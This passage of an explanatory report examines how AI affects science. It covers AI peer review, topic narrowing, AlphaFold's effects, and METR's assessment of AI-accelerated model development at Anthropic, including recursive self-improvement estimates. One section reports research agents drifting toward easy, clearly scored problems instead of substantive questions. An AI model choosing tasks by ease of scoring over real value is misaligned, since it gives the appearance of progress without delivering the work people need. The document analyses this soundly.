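Journals were already publishing many wrong results when writing a paper was still slow. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites large replication projects that reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

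### Whether AI can do the checking

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model caught 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of its warnings pointed to a known error. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026). The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

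Some of that improvement may come from the test's use of planted errors. A planted error contradicts the rest of an otherwise sound paper, which could make it easier to find than a mistake that runs through the whole argument. Litvak also did not count false alarms, which largely determine how much work an editor saves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error, and the AI catches 71 of those but also flags a fifth of the 900 sound papers. The editor then has to examine 251 papers instead of 1,000, but misses 29 flawed ones. If the AI flags 90% of the sound papers, the editor has to examine 881.

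For now, a specialist working with an AI model does better than the model alone. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several models to check four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. One of the papers, from 1985, has more than 2,000 citations. Toda concludes that a competent person with a leading model can do better than current peer review, but that AI can't yet refute economic theory by itself. The test covered only four papers, and Toda already knew where the errors were. Mathematicians have a better way to check results, the proof assistant Lean, but only 127 of the 372 solutions in OpenAI's October release came with a machine-checkable proof. Specialists have to read the rest, many of which are over 100 pages long.

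AI that helps referees read faster may still not stop the queue of papers from growing. If submissions keep doubling every two years and the number of referees stays the same, the time each paper takes would have to halve every two years.

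## Which questions scientists study when they use AI

Discoveries have sped up most clearly in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer. If scientists see that AI helps most with such questions, they may study them more often. AI would then change what people discover as well as how fast they discover it.

Solid-state batteries carry charge through a solid instead of the usual liquid. The solid has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture and recycle. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI steers researchers towards problems with plenty of data and a clear score, in this case conductivity. Suppose each problem takes a team a year, and AI cuts the conductivity work to three months. The team can now publish four conductivity papers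 in the time it needs for one on stability. If poor stability is keeping the battery off the market, the four papers don't bring it closer to sale.

AI could also have the opposite effect, because it makes unfamiliar subjects easier to learn. There is evidence for both.

### Forty-five years of papers that use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 41.3 million papers for a drift towards data-rich problems. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many people develop AI methods instead of applying them.

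A language model called BERT, trained on titles and abstracts, identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Experts also labelled a sample of 1,320 papers. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, on a measure that falls both when it misses AI papers and when it flags others by mistake.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Part of the gap may exist because one AI paper was enough to count as a user, so people who wrote more papers were more likely to be counted, as in the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues. The lead persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have fully established that AI caused it. Even if it didn't, seeing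 AI users do this well gives young scientists a reason to choose questions that suit AI.

To measure breadth, they used a second model, which turns each title and abstract into 768 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, so papers on similar topics lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers that used AI at random from a field and measured the distance from their average position to the farthest paper. They did the same with 1,000 papers that did not use AI, keeping the samples equal because a larger set of papers usually reaches farther. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

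The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, not a fall over time, although Hao and colleagues write that AI "shrinks" the range of topics. Papers that use any one method tend to cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't use it. Physics papers that use telescopes, for example, are mostly about space. AI narrows science as a whole only if its users would otherwise have studied something more unusual, and this comparison can't show whether they would have.

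Hao and colleagues studied why AI papers cluster. They found that scientists adopted AI more in topics with more available data, but that adoption had almost no relationship with how popular, highly cited or well funded a topic already was. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce, will get less attention.

Hao and colleagues also report 22% less "follow-on engagement" for AI papers, which measures how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. If ten papers cite one study, 45 pairs could be linked by a citation. With nine links, engagement is 20%, and a 22% drop would leave about seven links. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. Another explanation is that people in unrelated fields cite an AI paper for its method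 and have no reason to cite one another. Papers that cite an AI paper cover slightly more ground than those that cite other papers (3.46%), which fits this explanation.

Most of this evidence predates generative AI. The most common techniques in the sample include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images. Scientists need a suitable data set to use either technique, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a question. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from 2023 onwards but call that part of the analysis preliminary.

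### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021 researchers had worked out the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins. In July of that year, Google DeepMind released its AlphaFold2 system along with free predictions of the shapes of 365,000 proteins, and a year later the predictions covered more than 200 million.

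Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release as a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects some subjects much more than others. They used a database of about 570,000 important proteins. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8%, so the predictions added little for these proteins. For the other 92%, scientists went from no structure to a fairly reliable one almost overnight. Hill and Stein compared how fast research on the two groups grew, leaving out papers that only reported structures.

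Before 2021, research on previously unsolved proteins and research on solved ones grew at similar rates. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the gap was 35% to 40%.

One of these papers came from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish. The team knew that the egg protein Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led them to suspect that Tmem81, a sperm protein nobody had linked to reproduction, combines with two others to bind to Bouncer, and experiments supported this.

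The percentages are a better measure of the direction of research than of its pace. If papers on unsolved proteins rose 10% and papers on solved ones fell 10%, the relative increase would be 22% even if the total stayed the same.

It is also uncertain how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. If the gap in 2024 were all additional papers, they would make up about a quarter of that year's research on unsolved proteins. But only two or three papers in every hundred cite AlphaFold's main publications. Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. DeepMind made no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared short unsolved proteins with and without predictions. Research on those with predictions grew much faster, by a factor of between 2 and 200 in 2024. That range is too wide to show how large the effect was, but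 the faster growth supports the view that the predictions attracted research.

Structural biologists, whose work AlphaFold seemed most likely to replace, kept depositing new experimental structures at almost the same rate after its release. Over 60% of the latest deposits used data collected after the release, so the biologists weren't just finishing old projects. A prediction usually shows a protein in its default shape, while an experiment can show how that shape changes when a drug binds to it. Hill and Stein also note that biologists may prefer the work they trained for.

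Many structural biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions to help with experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, software can work out a structure more easily if it starts from a similar known shape, called a template. Before 2021, unusual proteins often had no template. By early 2024, when researchers used a template to solve the structure of a protein and no similar protein had an experimental structure, the template came from AlphaFold more than half the time.

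The effect had not reached drug development after three years. Drug developers begin by testing which small molecules bind to a protein, and Hill and Stein found no increase in such tests on the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is noisy, since only 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests, and companies don't publish much of this work. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Before testing molecules on a protein, a company needs evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease have increased, so drug tests may follow.

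Hill and Stein's study is the closest look so far at how one AI tool's effects pass through the innovation loop. AlphaFold does one well-defined task and has a clear release date, and public databases record what happened at the next steps. The discredited MIT paper claimed to trace AI's effects through a company, but Hill and Stein used data that others can check. Their results fit the models with slow tasks, because a very large gain at one step has led to a moderate gain at the next and no detectable gain after that.

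They also point to a gap in Hao and colleagues' evidence. A biologist who uses an AlphaFold prediction to choose a protein may never mention AI in the title or abstract, and BERT would classify the paper as non-AI. Some research that AI made possible in neglected areas would therefore be counted in the comparison group, making that group look broader.

### Where a tool helps most

The two studies need not contradict each other, because AI tools differ in where they help. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) models a researcher who can pursue only one project and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, a familiar protein is worth 1 if the project succeeds, an unfamiliar one is worth 3, and both cost the same to study.

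| Situation | Familiar protein: chance and expected payoff | Unfamiliar protein: chance and expected payoff | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60%, 0.60 | 15%, 0.45 | Familiar |
| AI that helps most where much is known | 90%, 0.90 | 18%, 0.54 | Familiar |
| AI that helps most where little is known | 66%, 0.66 | 30%, 0.90 | Unfamiliar |

Both tools raise the chance of success for both proteins, but only the second leads the researcher to switch. A tool's effect on this choice depends on the ratio of the chance of success with the tool to the chance without it. When that ratio is higher for familiar projects, as it is for the first tool (1.5 against 1.2), the tool reinforces the existing pattern of research. The first tool also has the higher average success rate, 54% against 48%, so a benchmark that reported only the average would rank it higher even though it does less for exploration.

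Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold resembles the second tool. It learned general regularities about how proteins fold, so it works well even on proteins unlike any that experimenters have solved. In crystallography, starting from a known shape used to help only when somebody had already solved the structure of a similar protein.

Sun and colleagues' data support this view. The share of structure projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated among proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions and did not appear in papers that didn't cite AlphaFold. Laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, and the researchers can't fully rule that out as a cause.

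Many of the AI methods in Hao and colleagues' sample probably resemble the first tool. A network trained on thousands of photographs to spot skin cancer will be of little help with a disease that has ten recorded cases.

### Language models and an individual's range

A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar field's vocabulary and methods, which should make it easier to work there. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) traced the publications of 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. The 2025 share was about a quarter higher than expected from the earlier trend.

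Scientists whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing moved into new fields more than others, and the gap grew after 2022. They were already doing so before ChatGPT existed, so part of the gap reflects who chose to use AI. The range of their work also depended less on having co-authors from other fields, perhaps because AI sometimes stands in for a colleague who knows the other subject. That would ease the burden of knowledge.

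Science as a whole can narrow even as individual scientists broaden their work. If ten scientists with one project each, all in different fields, add a second project in the same eleventh field, each scientist now works in two fields, but half of all the projects are in one field. Zheng and colleagues found no sign of such crowding. After 2022, scientists who published outside their own field spread more evenly across other fields, and papers became less concentrated on popular topics.

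*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the technical terms in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics papers stayed about as varied as before. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, well before chatbots, as the field concentrated on deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of this disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about things like licences and authors' roles. Two randomly chosen papers share so few terms that the measure of difference between them is always close to its maximum, so it could miss a modest narrowing within a specialty.

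Language models also seem to lead people to read more varied work. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing with visits from Google. Bing users opened books 26% more often, relative to Google users, and found newer and less-cited papers. Scientists who adopted AI for writing were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer.

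Programmers leave a more detailed record, because the code-sharing site GitHub logs each change they make. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise Python code written by AI, then compared periods when the same programmer used more AI with periods when they used less. They also recorded which libraries (packages of ready-made code) each programmer combined. Somebody who combines a mapping library with a language-processing one for the first time is probably building something new to them. The researchers found that AI users also tried more combinations that nobody on GitHub had used before.

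The effect is small. In the final figures, reported in Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), AI use at the average US level raised the number of new combinations by 2.7%, almost entirely among experienced programmers. It also raised output by 3.6%, so programmers may have tried more combinations simply because they wrote more code. Beginners used AI more than experienced programmers did but gained no measurable benefit.

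### When AI chooses the question

In all of this evidence, people still decided what to study. AI agents can now propose questions and experiments themselves, and early tests suggest they tend to propose easy ones.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that set their own research questions. A scientist who had published on one of the agents' topics rated 24 proposals that went beyond the scientist's own paper. Three quarters scored 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details. In another task, agents often worked on improving a memory system's performance, where a clear score showed them whether they were making progress. This is a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Giving the agents a supervisor and periods of reflection reduced the problem but did not remove it. A single rater may undervalue questions that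 differ from their own, so the exact scores matter less than the overall pattern.

Agents can also miss something because of how they choose experiments. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, gave two AI systems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, starting data that left out a narrow peak, and let them decide what to measure next. AI scientists often fit several possible curves to the data and take the next measurement where the curves disagree most. Simple curves tend to agree across a gap with no data, so an agent following this rule has no reason to measure there. Both systems measured inside the peak's region less often than a random search did, and the one that followed the rule more closely missed the peak in all 32 trials. If a peak covers 5% of the range, 20 random measurements have a 64% chance of hitting it at least once.

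### What funders and tool-makers could do

A field can become rich in data because people pay to collect it. At $100,000 each, the roughly 130,000 protein structures that existed before AlphaFold would have cost about $13 billion. Since the 1990s, researchers have also had to deposit a structure in a public database before they can publish a paper on it. AlphaFold learned from these structures. Funders could build similar collections in neglected fields. In its summary of Hao and colleagues' study, the University of Chicago also suggests directly rewarding work in data-poor areas. Without such rewards, a scientist who spends five years gathering data may lose out to colleagues who publish quickly from existing data.

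The drug results suggest that funders who want new drugs could also pay for cell and animal experiments on the proteins that AlphaFold has just made easier to study. Even when a protein's structure is almost free, companies lack evidence of what the protein does in the body, and getting that evidence still takes experiments.

Tool-makers could report a model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases separately from its average accuracy, so that scientists know when to rely on it in a new area. AlphaFold already attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, and Sun and colleagues found that research moved towards new proteins where those scores were high. DeepMind published predictions for nearly every known protein, including many that nobody had asked about.

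Developers of agents that choose their own experiments could reserve some of those experiments for regions without data. Cang's agents succeeded when they measured such a region early and then took more measurements around anything odd. Reserving a tenth of the experiments for these regions would slow the rest of the work by about a tenth, which would be worthwhile if they contain something new.

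## AI used to build better AI

Agents do best when experiments are cheap, data is plentiful and results are easy to score, and AI research meets all three conditions. An agent can change a few lines of a training program, train a small model and see within hours whether it makes fewer errors than the old one. If scientists drift towards questions that AI answers well, they should put a great deal of effort into AI research.

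The innovation loop is also shorter in AI research than in most fields. Usually somebody has to turn a discovery into a product before it can help other people make more discoveries. In AI research, the product can also do research, so when a company finishes a better model, its engineers can use it to help develop the next one the same day, without building a factory first. By contrast, AlphaFold's predictions had not measurably increased drug tests three years after their release.

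A full round still takes weeks or months, because the company has to train and test the next model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. That suggests a new model every month or two, although work on one probably overlaps with work on the next.

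A short loop speeds up progress only if each model noticeably helps build the next one, and AI companies don't publish most of the evidence on whether it does.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

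METR saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, records of how efficient training had become, headcount, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal staff surveys. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index of benchmark scores. It plotted each model's score against its date and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

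METR's overall judgement also draws on interviews and private data. It thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The slope depends on how an analyst treats the Mythos family of models. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the line allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. If Mythos had brought only a one-off jump, later models would have returned to the old slope, but METR's data suggest they did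 not.

| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, a jump and then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Ord, allowing for a jump | 1.4 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row matters most for applying the result beyond Anthropic. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, because the company tuned them less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did, or Anthropic may have been behind and caught up.

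All of these estimates rely on tasks that are easy to grade, which could make progress look faster than it is in ordinary work. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard coding benchmark. The index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to settle Millennium Prize Problems.

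Anthropic set its own warning line at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, the company said the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as telling reporters that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line.

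### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the company is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The obvious alternative explanation was more computing power. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspected that Anthropic had made an unusually large one-off increase in compute, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use. METR, which could see the company's training records, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power was already growing every year before October 2025, so that growth was part of the old trend.

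METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could each have started it. But the effect of a one-time boost should fade. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort in AI triples every year. At that rate, under the ideas production function from earlier sections, a sudden doubling of effort followed by its usual growth would double the rate of progress at first, but leave it only 20% above the old rate a year later. Keeping progress at twice the old rate would require further boosts, which AI tools that improve every few months could provide.

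The timing also fits, since the line turns upward in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. Anthropic's researchers said AI helped a lot, especially with trying out many ideas at once. By the company's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. But METR was told that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than doing research independently. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

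The blogger nostalgebraist makes the best public objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models may have come from a change in training rather than from AI assistance. The best score on the Epoch index among all companies' models also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers started to train models to reason at length before answering. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Scores for Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by about the same amount. Nobody credits AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so Anthropic may have gone through the same change in training a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models.

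This objection also weakens the argument from fading. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well beyond the introduction of reasoning models, so a new way of training can evidently keep producing gains for a long time, perhaps because it gives companies a new way to use computing power. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 as a reason its figure could be too high. The public data cannot separate the effect of adopting reasoning late from the effect of AI assistance. They would if Anthropic's line became steeper again, or if rivals that adopted reasoning early showed a second break.

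METR had more evidence than the public data. Its full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord's objection by pointing out that the test scores were only the part of the case that METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

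That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR has some claim to trust because most of the staff on the project changed their minds. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of part of the report, shows that they had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely. But METR also acknowledges that the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The doubling is fairly well supported for Anthropic, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

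### Twelve times as productive, eight times as much code

Some figures from inside Anthropic are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Mythos 5 was half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. It had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing (METR, 2026). In the same review, METR also noted that people judge their own speed badly, as programmers did in its 2025 trial.

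Self-reported speedups also seem to overstate how much AI raises the value of people's work. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Someone who goes from making one chart a week to twelve makes charts 12 times as fast, but the extra eleven may have little value. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's trial was measuring a slowdown.

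Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a way to test claims about how much AI raises productivity. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI and have all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

*When AI Builds Itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is a count and does not depend on anyone's impression, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and Claude writes most of them.

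Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR worked out what the eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as good and as compact as the old. Kwa concluded that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, although others at METR disagree. The reasoning starts from the fact that researchers do other things besides coding. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of one. Then:

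gain in output = (increase in code)^(share of time that went to coding)

If coding used to take half the researcher's time, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much output (8^0.5). The table shows how this estimate changes if coding used to take a smaller share of the time, or if half of the additional code is padding.

| Increase in useful code | Coding was half the job | Coding was a quarter of the job |
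|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |

An elasticity of 0.5 changes each of these figures by less than 0.2. Although AI helps less when tasks depend on one another, the change is small because the calculation starts from the code that people merged. If code were useful only alongside other work, researchers would have merged eight times as much of it only if they were also getting more of the other work done.

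They might have done so if writing code had come to take almost no effort. One reader who replied to Kwa reported that their team can now test many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. In that case most of the extra code has little value, and the bottom row of the table is the better guide. METR's estimate for the company is consistent with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 times per researcher and harder to reconcile with a twelvefold gain.

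### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google attributed this to increased computing power and investment in the organisation.

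The two companies may really differ. If Google adopted reasoning training earlier, it would have had less catching up to do, and its line would show no break in late 2025. Google also differed at the start in how it used agents. If people have to guide nearly nine in ten changes, they can complete far fewer than if agents finished them alone. But each company used its own index, and no outsider has checked Google's figures as METR checked Anthropic's. AI could also be helping even if the line is steady. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab whose other inputs grew more slowly than before might have needed AI to stay on trend.

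Google's message changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls the lab's chief, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been referring to models released after the October report, or using the term for any help that AI gives its developers. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and Google has not published new figures to support it.

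In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code. Using these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

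Standard scaling laws instead predict that progress on this measure will slow if computing power grows at a steady pace, because each tenfold increase in a company's computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. Unless OpenAI raised its computing power extraordinarily fast, something else must have improved, such as the data, the design of the models or the way they learn.

Loss has an advantage over a benchmark index because reasoning training comes after pretraining, so it cannot explain the change. But it is unclear from the record whether people or AI systems found the improvements. The record also covers only code. If that code is recent, AI wrote much of it, and text by similar models is easier for a model to predict. A sevenfold change in the loss is also not comparable with METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, because nobody knows how much a given fall in loss adds to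 what a model can do.

The three companies' records are therefore less consistent than the headlines of November 2026 suggest. Two show a clear break in the trend, though in different quantities and at different times, and the third showed none in October.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress can speed up with AI's help and then settle at a new steady pace. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement at least as large, which is the explosion condition applied to AI research.

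*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR introduced in a July 2026 note, estimates the gain per point on the Epoch index at 9%. The loop needs 15%, so the feedback is 60% as strong as necessary. The estimate relies on engineers' own reports, so a check that doesn't use them would help.

METR's study of Anthropic offers a rough one. Suppose that research effort from people and computers keeps tripling each year, and that AI started to help in October 2025 with a given strength of feedback. The equation then gives the following speeds, whatever beta is, as long as it is above zero:

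| Strength of feedback, as a share of what the loop needs | Speed after one year | Speed in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.15 times | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 3 times | keeps rising |

METR estimates that AI had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level after a year, which matches the row for 60%. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that AI was no help before October 2025 and that the index depends only on software. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also covers everything from weak feedback to a loop that already sustains itself. But the table shows that the same speed-up in one year could lead to very different futures. At 60%, Anthropic would speed up for another couple of years and then level off at 2.5 times its old pace.

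The strength could rise above 60% as better models take over more of the work, and METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is far more sceptical, arguing that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If so, AI would have sped Anthropic up by only 7% to 15% in its first year. That estimate is too low if METR is right about the 80%, but a small effect from AI would fit the data just as well if nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training caused most of the break.

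Naam's other evidence concerns the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's chart of task lengths, which is based on tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and from June to October 2026 their length grew much more slowly than forecast.

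Naam's data cover nearly the same months as METR's work at Anthropic, but they include little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable records. The two sets of evidence also measure different things. An agent that can reliably finish only short tasks may still speed up research a good deal if a researcher can hand it dozens a day, which is close to what METR's interviewees described. But such an agent could not do the research by itself, and the models that predict an explosion from software research alone assume that AI does all of it. Naam's data are therefore better evidence against AI soon taking over research than against a twofold speed-up.

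### Computing power and experiments

Testing each idea that an agent proposes still takes computing power. A researcher who asks Claude for ten ideas instead of one needs to run ten experiments, and experiments on large models are expensive. If computing power is scarce, generating ideas faster mostly increases the number of experiments waiting to run.

METR found no evidence that limits on training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would stop AI progress over the next 12 months. But its view of several limits changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't see which limits METR had worried about.

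A company has to divide its computing power between running agents and running their experiments. If it raises the agents' share from 10% to 40%, it can run four times as many agents but only two thirds as many experiments. The effect on the speed of research depends on theta, which is higher when agents can more easily make up for missing experiments. If research depends equally on agents and experiments, progress becomes 1.14 times as fast with a theta of −1 and 1.6 times as fast with a theta of 0. Estimates of theta for AI research differ so much that either result is possible.

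The same arithmetic gives a possible explanation for the gap between the staff polls and the company's progress, but the staff estimates are more likely to be too high. If thinking and coding became 12 times as fast while experiments ran no faster, the pace would rise 1.85 times, which is almost exactly what METR measured. Anthropic would then already be close to the limit, because even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace, and researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers. METR would probably have noticed that, since it asked about experiment compute directly.

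AI can loosen the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. In the example of the divided computers, if agents cut that amount by a third, the company could run as many experiments as before along with four times as many agents. Progress would then be 1.6 times as fast even with theta at −1. Agents can also stop hopeless experiments early or test ideas on small models first, though some methods that help a small model fail at full scale.

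Total computing power depends on chip factories, which take years to build. AI labs can outbid other customers for existing chips, but together they can't get more than manufacturers produce. Hardware progress is the largest term in Davidson and colleagues' model, but the evidence so far of acceleration inside AI companies concerns software. If software progress speeds up faster than the chip supply grows, it will depend more and more on how much can be learned from each experiment.

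## From discoveries to products, patents and productivity

Outside AI companies, discoveries take longer to produce benefits. Customers have to buy the resulting product, and firms often have to reorganise before output per hour rises. Product releases, patents and productivity statistics track these steps, but they become available later than counts of papers and proofs.

### More add-ons, but not newer ones

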